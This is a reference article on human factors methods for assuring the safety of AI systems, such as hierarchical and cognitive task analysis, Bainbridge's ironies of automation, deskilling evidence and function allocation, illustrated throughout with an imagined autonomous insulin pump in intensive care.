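# Human factors methods in the safety assurance of AI systems

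## What human factors and safety assurance are

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the discipline that studies and designs how people interact with equipment, tasks and organisations. On many kitchen hobs, for example, the four knobs sit in a row while the burners form a square, so cooks light the wrong burner. A human factors specialist would treat this as a design problem first and move the knobs. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), a white paper from CIEHF, Britain's professional body for the field, has the stated aim of promoting "systems thinking" about AI, which means attention to how the parts of a workplace affect one another.

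Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a lift inspector tests the brake, reads the maintenance log and certifies the lift to carry eight people. The certificate does not cover any other use, such as carrying nine people. What counts as acceptable is a social judgement. At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University distinguished risk, which people can measure, from safety, which depends on an agreement about how much risk to accept.

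Four more terms recur throughout. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob, even if no child ever pulls it. A performance requirement is a testable statement of how well, how fast or how reliably someone or something must do a task. For a smoke alarm, "75 decibels at the pillow with the bedroom door shut" is a performance requirement because anyone with a sound meter can check it, whereas "loud" is too vague to test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The organiser of a village firework display makes a small one when she tells the council where the crowd will stand and at what wind speed she will cancel, and encloses the site plan and the supplier's data sheet. The joint system is the people and the AI considered as a single unit that does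 the work. For example, a driver and a satnav can still reach their destination when the satnav suggests a closed road, if the driver sees the sign and takes another route.

The running example is an insulin pump in intensive care, taken from *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020). The imagined patient is 68 and has diabetes and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pump checks the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe by barcode, then starts without final human confirmation. It reads the patient's blood sugar continuously, learns how this patient responds to insulin, and changes the dose within programmed limits.

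### Why accuracy on test data is not enough

Developers usually test a model on records kept out of its training, and assurance often goes little further. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 safety projects, on systems from fruit-farm robots to unmanned ships. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for studying the wider work setting. The reviewers belong to the York centre whose programme supported the projects, and they advocate the approach they were looking for. Their finding covers only that programme and does not establish whether the other 21 systems were unsafe.

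A sepsis model used in many American hospitals looked accurate or no better than chance depending on which of its risk scores were counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020. It measured how well they separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model reached 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, and 0.47 with only those from before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis.

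Those three figures describe the same model but differ in whether a clinician could still have learned something from it. In that earliest window, only 5% of the stays that crossed the hospital's alert threshold were sepsis cases, and a nurse with other patients cannot keep following up nineteen false alarms for each true one. Newer sepsis models score better, but their evaluators also have to decide when to stop counting predictions.

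Who receives the output also matters, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI advice to clinicians. In one, a sepsis alert led to earlier antibiotics only when the nurse acknowledged it and intended to notify the physician immediately. Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on how alerts are routed and what people do with them as on the model's accuracy. None of the nine studies sent the same alert to two different groups of staff, so this remains an inference.

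One of the nine gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) compares their results with the model's own. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians with access to it and 74% for those without. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from access, but physicians with access still scored well below the model alone.

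Sometimes it does pass, as in a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, where AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a flagged spot with little effort, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, the insulin pump falls between the two cases, because a nurse can read the blood sugar at a glance but cannot see why the pump set this dose.

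### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of how automation affects the people who work with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with examples from cockpits. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators to eliminate human error. Bainbridge responded with an argument rather than an experiment, and each of its premises could be true or false independently of the others.

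The argument begins with the claim that automation takes the easy work. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for any of them. A participant in the National Academies workshop described a call centre that automated its low-intensity calls. Staff then went from one difficult caller to the next without a break, and their stress and anxiety rose. This is a single case reported without figures, but it shows the same problem in a setting far from a control room.

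Operators also have to watch the system, but Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for judging even that, which is why Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

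Meanwhile, operators lose skills they don't practise. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects. Knowledge fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the result, and retrieve it well only if they use it often. An operator who hasn't been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it, which manual operators used to get by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. The rare hard cases usually arise because something has already gone wrong, and handling them takes someone more skilled and less burdened than average.

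Bainbridge's final irony follows from these premises. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. Bainbridge offered remedies, each with limits. A plant can shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a recent economic model of the same trade-off, in which a firm gives up some output now to keep its workers' skills for when the AI fails.

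### What has been answered since

Researchers have tested the premise about skill most directly, with mixed results. Sujan and colleagues report a simulator experiment with 16 Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even where they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge was therefore too pessimistic about these pilots' manual skills, but more accurate about their knowledge.

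Two studies of colonoscopy seem to conflict on whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI use, over 5,013 procedures, and found no loss of skill. The six experienced doctors in the group found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI use and 27.2% after. But the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial weakens the case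 for rapid deskilling but doesn't rule it out, and neither study covers years of use.

The premise about watching has held up better. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates it as a "conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley cites a count of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count supports the mechanism, but without a matching figure for accidents that automation prevented, it doesn't show whether automation made flying safer overall. Endsley adds that a system that keeps learning can change after its users have worked out how it behaves, a difficulty that Bainbridge's plants did not pose.

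The Swedish mammography trial suggests that the "impossible task" is possible in some settings. Supervision can work where checking an output takes a person much less effort than producing it.

Much of the current argument concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who start their careers with agents may never build the skill needed to oversee them. Bainbridge had raised the same worry about automated plants, whose first supervisors relied on what they had learned as manual operators. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user can keep approving an agent's actions while reviewing them only superficially, so a log full of approvals is weak evidence of effective oversight. Lawmakers still rely on human overseers, and the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so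 that people can oversee them effectively. Yet a 2022 survey of 41 government oversight policies, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight such policies require.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

The designers Bainbridge described went wrong partly because they did not know what operators did all day. Human factors describes this gap as the difference between work-as-imagined, the job as procedures describe it, and work-as-done, the job as people do it. For example, a recipe gives the flour by weight, but a cook who makes the bread every week goes by the feel of the dough.

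In intensive care, the protocol requires a doctor to prescribe a drug before a nurse gives it. The clinicians who worked with Sujan and colleagues said that nurses sometimes give the drug first and get the prescription afterwards, depending on how risky the drug is, how urgently the patient needs it and whether a doctor is free. A pump that could not start without an electronic order would follow the protocol but prevent this practice, and staff under pressure would probably find a way around the restriction.

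Sujan and colleagues propose a manual override, with automatic reminders to the doctor to complete the order. An override also bypasses a check meant to catch mistakes, and they give no figures for how often nurses work this way or how often it goes wrong. Designers who know about the practice therefore still have to decide whether to include an override, a decision that those who have read only the protocol will make without realizing it.

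### From describing the work to arguing the case

Each method in the rest of this reference produces material for the next. The pump entries below are illustrative.

| Step | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the work | Observation, interviews and written procedures | An account of the tasks and when people do them, often as a hierarchical task analysis (goals broken into sub-goals) |
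| Divide the work | That account, the AI's abilities, and the staff's skills and time | A list of who does what: the pump adjusts the dose, the nurse takes over when it cannot control the blood sugar |
| Predict failures | The divided list of tasks | Likely failures, their causes and the hazards they create: the nurse is with another patient and misses the alert |
| Set requirements | Those failures and hazards, and a judgement of acceptable risk | Performance requirements: a nurse responds to the alert within a stated number of minutes |
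| Test with users | The requirements, a prototype or finished pump, and nurses who did not design it | Measurements against each requirement, and failures that nobody predicted |
| Argue the case | The results of all the earlier steps | A safety case for this pump, in this kind of ward, with these staff |

In practice, the team also returns to earlier steps after testing. If nurses in a test respond too late, the designers might make the pump raise its alert sooner. An earlier alert will also sound for some patients whose blood sugar would have settled without help, so the team then has to revisit its failure predictions and consider how nurses will respond after repeated unnecessary alerts.

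## Task analysis: describing the work the AI will join

Task analysis is the systematic study of what people do to reach a goal and where they may fail. The most widely used form is hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which describes work as goals, sub-goals and plans for when to pursue each sub-goal. John Annett, K. D. Duncan and their colleagues developed it in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies suited repetitive physical jobs but were little help with jobs that were mostly watching instruments and deciding what to do.

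*Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) describes a method (HTA) with only three governing principles. In outline, a goal defines each task, goals divide into sub-goals, and each sub-goal matters because of what it contributes to the goal above it. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is too high. One nurse raises the insulin rate, while another finds a kink in the tube and straightens it. HTA places both actions under the same sub-goal, lowering blood sugar, whereas a list of actions would not show that they are related.

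### Carrying out an HTA

The analyst begins by setting the analysis's purpose and boundary. Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the purpose determines how much detail the analyst needs. Instructions for complete novices have to cover far more than a comparison of two pump designs for experienced nurses. The boundary determines which work to leave out, such as the pharmacist's part in supplying the insulin.

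The analyst then agrees on the goal with designers, managers and the people who do the work. Annett suggests asking what objective evidence would show that someone has reached the goal, and what would happen if nobody did. For an insulin infusion, the evidence might be the share of hours in which the patient's blood sugar stays within the prescribed range. Annett doubts that the rest of the analysis can be valid if the stakeholders cannot state the goal in terms of such evidence.

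Next the analyst collects data from several independent sources, such as manuals, accident records, interviews and observation. Each source has gaps. Someone who watches a ward for a week will probably not see the emergency that matters most, and equipment logs often contain little about what the staff were doing.

The basic unit is an operation, which has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. When a nurse adjusts insulin, the input is a blood sugar reading outside the target range, the action is a change in the infusion rate, and the feedback is a later reading back inside the range. Annett warns that analysts often underestimate problems with feedback, especially when it arrives long after the action. Insulin takes time to work, so a nurse who checks too soon may raise the rate again when the first increase was enough.

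The analyst splits the main goal into sub-goals that do not overlap and that together cover everything the goal requires. The sub-goals are numbered so that 4.2 is part of 4. The order of the work comes from the plan, not the numbers. In Annett's example of a supermarket checkout, the cashier sets up the till once at the start of the shift, repeats the same routine for every customer, and cleans the conveyor only if something spills. That plan contains a fixed order, a loop and a condition. Other plans leave the order free or require someone to do two things at once.

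Splitting tasks into subtasks could go on indefinitely, so the analyst needs a stopping rule. In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, written p × c, is acceptably low. For example, suppose a team rates the worst outcome 1,000 on an invented scale and accepts any product up to 0.1. It would stop splitting a task that could lead to that outcome once the probability of failure was no more than 1 in 10,000.

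- In one infusion out of 50, a nurse sticks on a label that the scanner cannot read. Sorting it out costs 1, so p × c is 0.02 and the analyst stops.
- In one infusion out of 1,000, a nurse keys in ten times the right rate. That costs 1,000, so p × c is 1, and the analyst splits the task further to find out how the slip could happen.

The rule depends heavily on the estimates. If the analyst had put the chance of the tenfold slip at one in 20,000, the product would have been 0.05 and the analysis would have stopped before reaching the more dangerous error. Analysts often have to guess both numbers, as Annett accepts, and they will nearly always have to for a new AI system.

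Finally, the analyst takes the draft back to the people who do the work and corrects it until they recognise their work in it. Omondi, Serem and colleagues (2018) did this for tube feeding of sick newborns in Kenyan hospitals, in *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*. Two nurses and a doctor wrote the draft from a procedures manual and their own experience, aiming for three to ten sub-goals under each goal. Four other nurses attended a day-long workshop on the method, reviewed the draft in pairs and discussed changes until they agreed. The final version had one goal, five sub-goals and 47 tasks at the lowest level.

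Sources differ on whether this counts as analysis. AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US government's healthcare research agency, calls the method mainly descriptive and typically of little direct use in choosing a design. Annett insists that the aim is to find likely failures and propose remedies, and ends the method by picking out the operations that fail the p × c test, then testing explanations and solutions for them. But Annett concedes that HTA supplies no list of diagnoses or remedies. In both accounts, the analyst has to come up with the design ideas.

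### The nurse's work before and after the AI pump

The insulin pump needs two such analyses, one of the nurse's work today and one of the work once the AI controls the dose. Sujan and colleagues made this comparison with a consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist. They used HTA to map the present process, predicted errors in it with a method called SHERPA, and then mapped the process with the new pump. On their automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and copies the one for self-driving cars, the imagined pump is at level 5. Today's "smart" pumps are at level 2. They can check the drug and the patient's identity, but the nurse still programs them.

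Both tables below are illustrative. They follow the published scenario where it gives details, but the breakdown, numbering and plans are invented and simplified, and no clinician has checked them.

**The nurse's work today**

| No. | Goal or task | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the patient's blood sugar within the prescribed range | Do 1, 2 and 3 in order. Repeat 4 every hour until the doctor stops the insulin. Do 5 at each shift change. |
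| 1 | Obtain the doctor's prescription | |
| 2 | Prepare the syringe | Do 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 in order. |
| 2.1 | Draw up and dilute the insulin | |
| 2.2 | Label the syringe | |
| 2.3 | Ask a second nurse to check it | |
| 3 | Start the infusion | Do 3.1 and 3.2 in either order, then 3.3, then 3.4. |
| 3.1 | Confirm the patient's identity | |
| 3.2 | Load the syringe and connect the line | |
| 3.3 | Program the rate | |
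| 3.4 | Press start | |
| 4 | Adjust the dose | Do 4.1, then 4.2. If the reading is outside the range, do 4.3. If it is dangerously low, do 4.4 instead. |
| 4.1 | Take a blood sample and read the sugar level | |
| 4.2 | Compare it with the range and with earlier readings | |
| 4.3 | Work out the new rate from the protocol and program it | |
| 4.4 | Stop the insulin, give glucose and call the doctor | |
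| 5 | Hand over to the next nurse | |

**The nurse's work with the AI pump**

| No. | Goal or task | Plan | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the patient's blood sugar within the prescribed range | Do 1, 2 and 3 in order. Do 4 alongside other work until the doctor stops the insulin. If the pump raises an alarm, or the nurse disagrees with the dose, do 5. Do 6 at each shift change. | Same goal, new plan |
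| 1 | Obtain an electronic prescription | If the doctor can give only a verbal order, use the override. | Changed |
| 2 | Prepare the syringe | As today. | Same |
| 3 | Start the infusion | Do 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 in order. | Changed |
| 3.1 | Load the syringe and connect the line | | Same |
| 3.2 | Scan the barcodes of patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | | Changed |
| 3.3 | Read the drug name and dose limits on the display | | New |
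| 4 | Supervise the pump | Do 4.1, then 4.2, at intervals. If an uncertainty marker appears, do both at once. | New |
| 4.1 | Read the blood sugar trend and the recent dose changes | | New |
| 4.2 | Judge whether those changes suit this patient | | New |
| 5 | Take back control | Do 5.1, then 5.2. Repeat 5.3 every hour. When the blood sugar settles, do 5.4. | New |
| 5.1 | Find out why the pump raised the alarm | | New |
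| 5.2 | Review its dose history and forecast, and choose a rate | | New |
| 5.3 | Sample the blood and adjust the dose by hand | As today's 4. | Now rare |
| 5.4 | Decide whether to return control to the pump | | New |
| 6 | Hand over to the next nurse | Do 6.1 and 6.2 in either order. | Changed |
| 6.1 | Describe the patient's condition | | Same |
| 6.2 | Explain the pump's recent dose changes, alarms and overrides | | New |

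The uncertainty marker comes from Sujan and colleagues' scenario, in which the pump's software estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale and a 30% chance that the current one is right. The pump switches scales and displays the marker to alert the clinician.

The nurse no longer does several tasks, including programming the starting rate, pressing start, taking the hourly sample and working out the new dose. The last two return in 5.3, where a nurse who may not have adjusted insulin by hand for months has to do so for a patient whose glucose the pump could not control. Bainbridge worried about this loss of practice, and the table shows which task it affects. The hourly sample also brought the nurse to the bedside. If those visits mattered for other reasons, such as noticing that a patient looked worse, the designers need to know before they remove them.

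Some of the differences are in the plans. Today the nurse can confirm the patient's identity and load the syringe in either order, because nothing happens until someone presses start. The AI pump starts itself once the barcodes match, so the nurse has to scan last unless the designers add another safeguard. Supervision, task 4, changes more. Today the nurse does it every hour, at a set time, whereas the new task 4 runs alongside everything else the nurse is doing. Annett identifies this kind of plan as an opportunity for inattention, distraction and overload. To reduce that risk, a designer might give the nurse a fixed time for each check.

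The AI pump also makes handover at shift change harder. A nurse who made all the dose changes during the night can usually explain them in the morning, but with the AI pump, the outgoing nurse can pass on only what the display showed and how they interpreted it.

Neither table shows much everyday variation. In the first, for example, task 2.3 assumes a full check every time. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, studied infusions in intensive care with the functional resonance analysis method, which maps how variation in one activity affects others. They found that staff differed in how thoroughly they double-checked drugs, had to decide which drugs to give first, and sometimes used a vein site with early signs of infection. They treat such variation as the way staff cope with conflicting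 demands, and as neither good nor bad in itself. An HTA can include some of this variation as conditions in its plans if the analyst knows about it.

### Cognitive task analysis

Most of the nurse's skill lies in task 4.2, judging whether the dose changes suit the patient, but it takes up only one line in the second table. Caird-Daley, Fletcher and Baker explain that HTA has trouble with such tasks because the operations at the bottom of the hierarchy are observable actions, while the plans stand for decisions that nobody can see. *Cognitive task analysis* (2006), a review chapter, concludes that traditional task descriptions are enough for physical steps but often inadequate for the thinking involved. Annett would partly disagree, since a plan such as "if x, do this" already implies that the person can recognise x. The plan shows the analyst where knowledge is needed, but someone still has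 to find out what that knowledge is.

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods that identify the cues, judgements and knowledge behind expert performance. Asking experts is not always enough. Annett recalls skilled operators who were unclear about which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked some of their sources of information showed that they were unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product.

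Gary Klein and colleagues developed one widely used CTA method, the critical decision method, in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks for a real incident in which the expert's skill made a difference, then goes over it several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The two of them then put the events on a timeline and mark the points at which the expert made a judgement or could have acted differently. At each point the interviewer asks questions such as these:

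- What did you see, hear or notice?
- What did you think was going on, and what did you expect to happen next?
- What were you trying to achieve?
- What else did you consider doing, and why did you reject it?
- Did it remind you of an earlier case?

The last round consists of "what if" questions. The interviewer might change a detail of the incident, or ask what a newly qualified nurse would have done at the same point.

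In an invented example for the pump, a nurse remembers lowering a patient's insulin at three in the morning although the last reading was normal. The patient was about to go for a scan, and a colleague had switched off the liquid feed. The nurse expected the patient's blood sugar to fall within the hour, having once seen another patient's fall dangerously low in the same way. An HTA would have recorded a reading within the range and therefore no reason to change the dose. The interview reveals a cue (the feed is off), an expectation (the sugar will fall) and a mistake that a novice might make (trusting the normal reading). It also shows the designers that a pump that measures only blood sugar cannot react until the fall has begun, so either the pump needs a signal from the feeding equipment or the nurse needs a way to enter that the feed is off.

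Goal-directed task analysis starts from a person's goals rather than a past incident. Mica Endsley developed it to find out what people need for situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The interviewer asks what the person is trying to achieve, which decisions that involves, and what they would ideally want to know for each decision. The questions leave out current equipment so that the answers do not just describe today's screens.

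For task 5, the nurse's goal is to keep the patient safe after the pump gives up control, and one decision is whether to keep the pump's last rate. To decide, the nurse has to perceive the latest reading, the current rate and whether the feed is running. They have to understand whether the patient has stopped responding to insulin or the line has come loose, and anticipate what the blood sugar will be in an hour if the rate stays the same. The HTA contained only "review its dose history and forecast". A long scrolling list of past doses would satisfy that requirement without helping the nurse tell a loose line from a resistant patient.

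The two interviews have different weaknesses. An incident that someone remembers well may be unusual, and people often recall events as more orderly than they were. A person asked what they would ideally want to know may list far more than they could use during an alarm, so the designers still have to find out which items matter most.

### How clinical researchers use these methods

*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 81 articles covering 80 studies of how qualified clinicians make decisions. Thirty of the studies were in surgery and 11 in intensive or critical care. The most common method was the critical decision method, used in 36 studies, followed by other cognitive task analysis (CTA) interviews, used in 30. Eleven studies used hierarchical task analysis (HTA), so researchers do not keep CTA and HTA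 strictly separate in practice.

Most of this work depends on what clinicians say. Researchers used interviews in 73 studies, observation in 27, and thinking aloud in 10. Swaby and colleagues warn that experts may leave out up to 70% of the steps and decisions a task requires when they describe it. That figure is the top of a range and comes from research on teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the neck, so it may not apply to insulin. CTA interviews are partly meant to recover the missing steps, but an analyst who never watches the work cannot tell how many are still missing.

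The studies also concentrated on ordinary events, with 64 examining routine or typical work, 13 examining challenging cases and only three examining rare ones. An analysis for the AI pump would need nearly the reverse proportions, because the nurse's hardest decisions come when the pump fails. The reviewers aimed to describe how researchers use CTA and did not grade the studies' quality, so their counts are evidence that the methods are popular in hospitals, but not that the results are accurate.

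### Can anyone analyse work that does not exist yet?

Task analysts learn about work by watching it and by talking to the people who do it, but no nurse has ever supervised the pump in the running example. A critic could therefore fairly call the second table above fiction, despite its numbers. Nurses are unlikely to supervise such a pump soon. It would need a link to electronic health records to post its alerts there, and *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of American hospitals have linked their pumps to these records.

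New work arguably inherits most of its goals from old work. In both tables, for example, the main goal and the preparation of the syringe are the same. Annett notes that few designs are totally new, so analysing a comparable existing system can reveal difficulties to avoid. Analysts can also look outside the hospital and study how people with type 1 diabetes check and override wearable pumps that already adjust their insulin automatically from a sensor. But wearers can often feel when something is wrong with their own bodies, whereas a nurse is watching someone who may be unconscious. Present work is therefore a good guide to tasks 1 to 3 and a weaker one to tasks 4 and 5.

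Analysts can study the new tasks by walking clinicians and designers through scenarios. Annett recommends asking designers "what if" questions when there are no performance data. Sujan and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians, in addition to the three who took part in the analysis, about how an autonomous pump might affect intensive care. The researchers' own questions about handover include whether the pump should raise an alarm as soon as it predicts trouble or only once it has failed, and whether it should alert the nurse at the bedside or send a message to a doctor elsewhere. Analysts don't need a working pump to see that task 5 depends on the answers. But if experts leave out steps when they describe work they know well, their accounts of what they would do in work they have never done deserve less trust.

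Analysts can get closer to real behaviour with a Wizard of Oz test, in which a person plays the AI. A hidden clinician sets the rate on a mock pump while a nurse looks after a simulated patient, and the analyst watches what the nurse does. But the clinician makes different mistakes from the pump, and the nurse's job in task 4.2 is to catch the pump's mistakes. The team can script errors for the clinician to make, but only errors that someone has already thought of.

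Short trials also miss how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers received training and specific instruction about the limits of an autonomous car. Within a week, they relied on it and spent most of their time reading or on their phones.

There is little published practice to settle the matter. Swaby and colleagues classed only two of their 80 studies as concerned with future decisions, and their example is a hypothetical patient with gallstones, not a new piece of equipment. However, their review excluded simulated settings, so it will have missed some relevant work. In aviation, SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) presents a three-phase framework for developing digital assistants, with HTA as the guiding tool. The project refined the framework alongside two of its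 own use cases. This shows that designers can use HTA during design, but checking their task descriptions would require comparing them with the work people did once the assistants were in use.

The objection therefore holds against anyone who presents the second table as a description of how nurses will work, but the table is still useful as a set of predictions. One prediction is that nurses will look at the blood sugar trend at regular intervals without a prompt. The team can test this with a mock pump, and again on the ward a few months after the real pump arrives.

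### How far analysts agree, and what it costs

Annett, who helped to invent HTA, writes that direct evidence of its reliability and validity is scarce. The real test would be to try out the recommendations from an analysis, but Annett says that such results "are rarely, if ever, reported". The best evidence Annett can offer is that people in many fields have kept using the method for more than 30 years. This suggests that they find it helpful, but it is weak evidence that two analysts would produce the same description.

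There is better evidence that beginners do HTA badly. In an experiment that Annett describes, students learned the main features of HTA and then analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea. They scored poorly, particularly on building the hierarchy. A second group with more training did better but still had problems. Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) report in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* that novices in such studies often produced something closer to a flowchart, and in one study typically wrote a single plan for the top level and none below it. Most had only a few hours of training, so their mistakes are not surprising.

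Professionals make some of the same omissions. Huddlestone and Stanton describe a survey of about 90 task analyses in the defence and nuclear industries. Half of the military reports included an HTA, but only a minority of these had developed the plans. Most of the nuclear ones had. Annett reports from the same survey that only half the studies specified a stopping rule and only a minority explained how their recommendations followed from the analysis. An HTA of the AI pump without plans would not show the change from an hourly loop to constant supervision, and showing that change is one of the main reasons for doing the analysis.

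The people who supply the information can also disagree. After the Kenyan team had agreed on a list of 47 feeding tasks, Omondi and colleagues asked eight other nurses, two from each of four hospitals, which of the tasks they shared with the babies' mothers. Tube feeding is officially the nurse's job, but the nurses reported sharing between 13% and 62% of the tasks, and in three of the four hospitals the two nurses' figures differed by more than 35 percentage points. The sample was small, and the nurses were questioned in a one-day workshop rather than observed at work, so the gap could reflect real differences in practice or different ideas of what sharing means. A team that interviewed only one nurse per hospital would have missed the differences within hospitals. For the pump, the equivalent precaution is to ask several nurses on different shifts and record where they disagree, without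 forcing a single answer.

Annett cites a study in which nine engineering students used 11 common human factors methods to evaluate a car radio. HTA took the longest, and the students preferred interviews and observation. Professional ergonomists in a survey considered HTA useful but thought it needed more training and practice than most methods. Each study was small or had a low response rate, but they still raise a doubt about frameworks like SafeTeam's, which is meant for people without human factors expertise but relies on HTA, a method that beginners find hard.

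Checking the analysis with staff is one of the main safeguards against these errors, but only if they can understand the analysis. Huddlestone and Stanton report that people unfamiliar with HTA sometimes misinterpreted the diagrams, and suggest that a revised notation could help. A nurse who approves a page of numbered boxes may not have noticed that a step is missing. Walking through the tasks at the bedside with the pump and an empty syringe takes longer, but makes the nurse more likely to point out where the analysis differs from what staff actually do.

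## Deciding what the person does and what the AI does

Function allocation is the human factors term for deciding which parts of the work go to people, which to machines and which to both. At a supermarket's self-service tills, for example, the customer scans the shopping and the machine adds up the prices, while someone stands nearby to check ages and restart frozen tills. The second task analysis of the insulin pump already assumed one such allocation, in which the pump sets the dose and the nurse supervises. To defend that choice, the designers have to compare it with other ways of dividing the work.

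### Fitts's list and its critics

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, in a report on air traffic control. They judged people better at noticing faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from cases and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at quick or forceful responses, routine repetition, short-term storage, calculation and doing many things at once. Such lists later became known as MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a further aim of the comparison, to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them through training, design and automation.

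Designers who followed Fitts's list literally would give each task to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. The pump would calculate doses, and the nurse would judge whether the patient looks ill. SafeTeam says this approach is easy to understand and covers both physical and mental work. It adds that Fitts meant the list as a general guide, whose entries were bound to change as machines improved. Fitts listed pattern recognition as a human strength in 1951, but radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with AI support than without it.

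There is less evidence for the list than its long use suggests. SafeTeam states that the approach has improved performance and situation awareness, but gives no figures. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, point out that Fitts and his colleagues wanted a research programme to measure people and machines on the same tasks. A designer who fills in the list for insulin dosing without such measurements is mostly recording opinions.

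Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that refining the list would not help. A machine that takes over a task changes how people work, and they have to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" The supermarket's helper has a job that did not exist when cashiers did the scanning. On the ward, the nurse who used to set the dose now has to interpret the pump's decisions and explain them to the next shift. Nobody could have found these tasks in Fitts's list beforehand, because the division of work creates them.

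The list also treats the division as permanent. When a person and a machine can both do a task acceptably, the work could move between them depending on which is free. A nurse with a quiet afternoon might adjust the insulin by hand for an hour, which would also preserve the skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. But everyone on the ward would always need to know whether the nurse or the pump is in charge.

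### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a finer division, based on how people process information. A system acquires information, analyses it, makes a decision and carries out the action, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. SafeTeam gives their aviation examples. Electronic flight strips help the controller acquire information by highlighting an aircraft with a problem. Another display does some of the analysis by projecting one aircraft's path onto the approach of another landing on a converging runway. At the decision stage, a ground proximity warning recommends a manoeuvre, while a more automated system takes control if the pilot does not respond. At the action stage, a computer can transfer an aircraft to the next sector once the controller has decided to hand it over.

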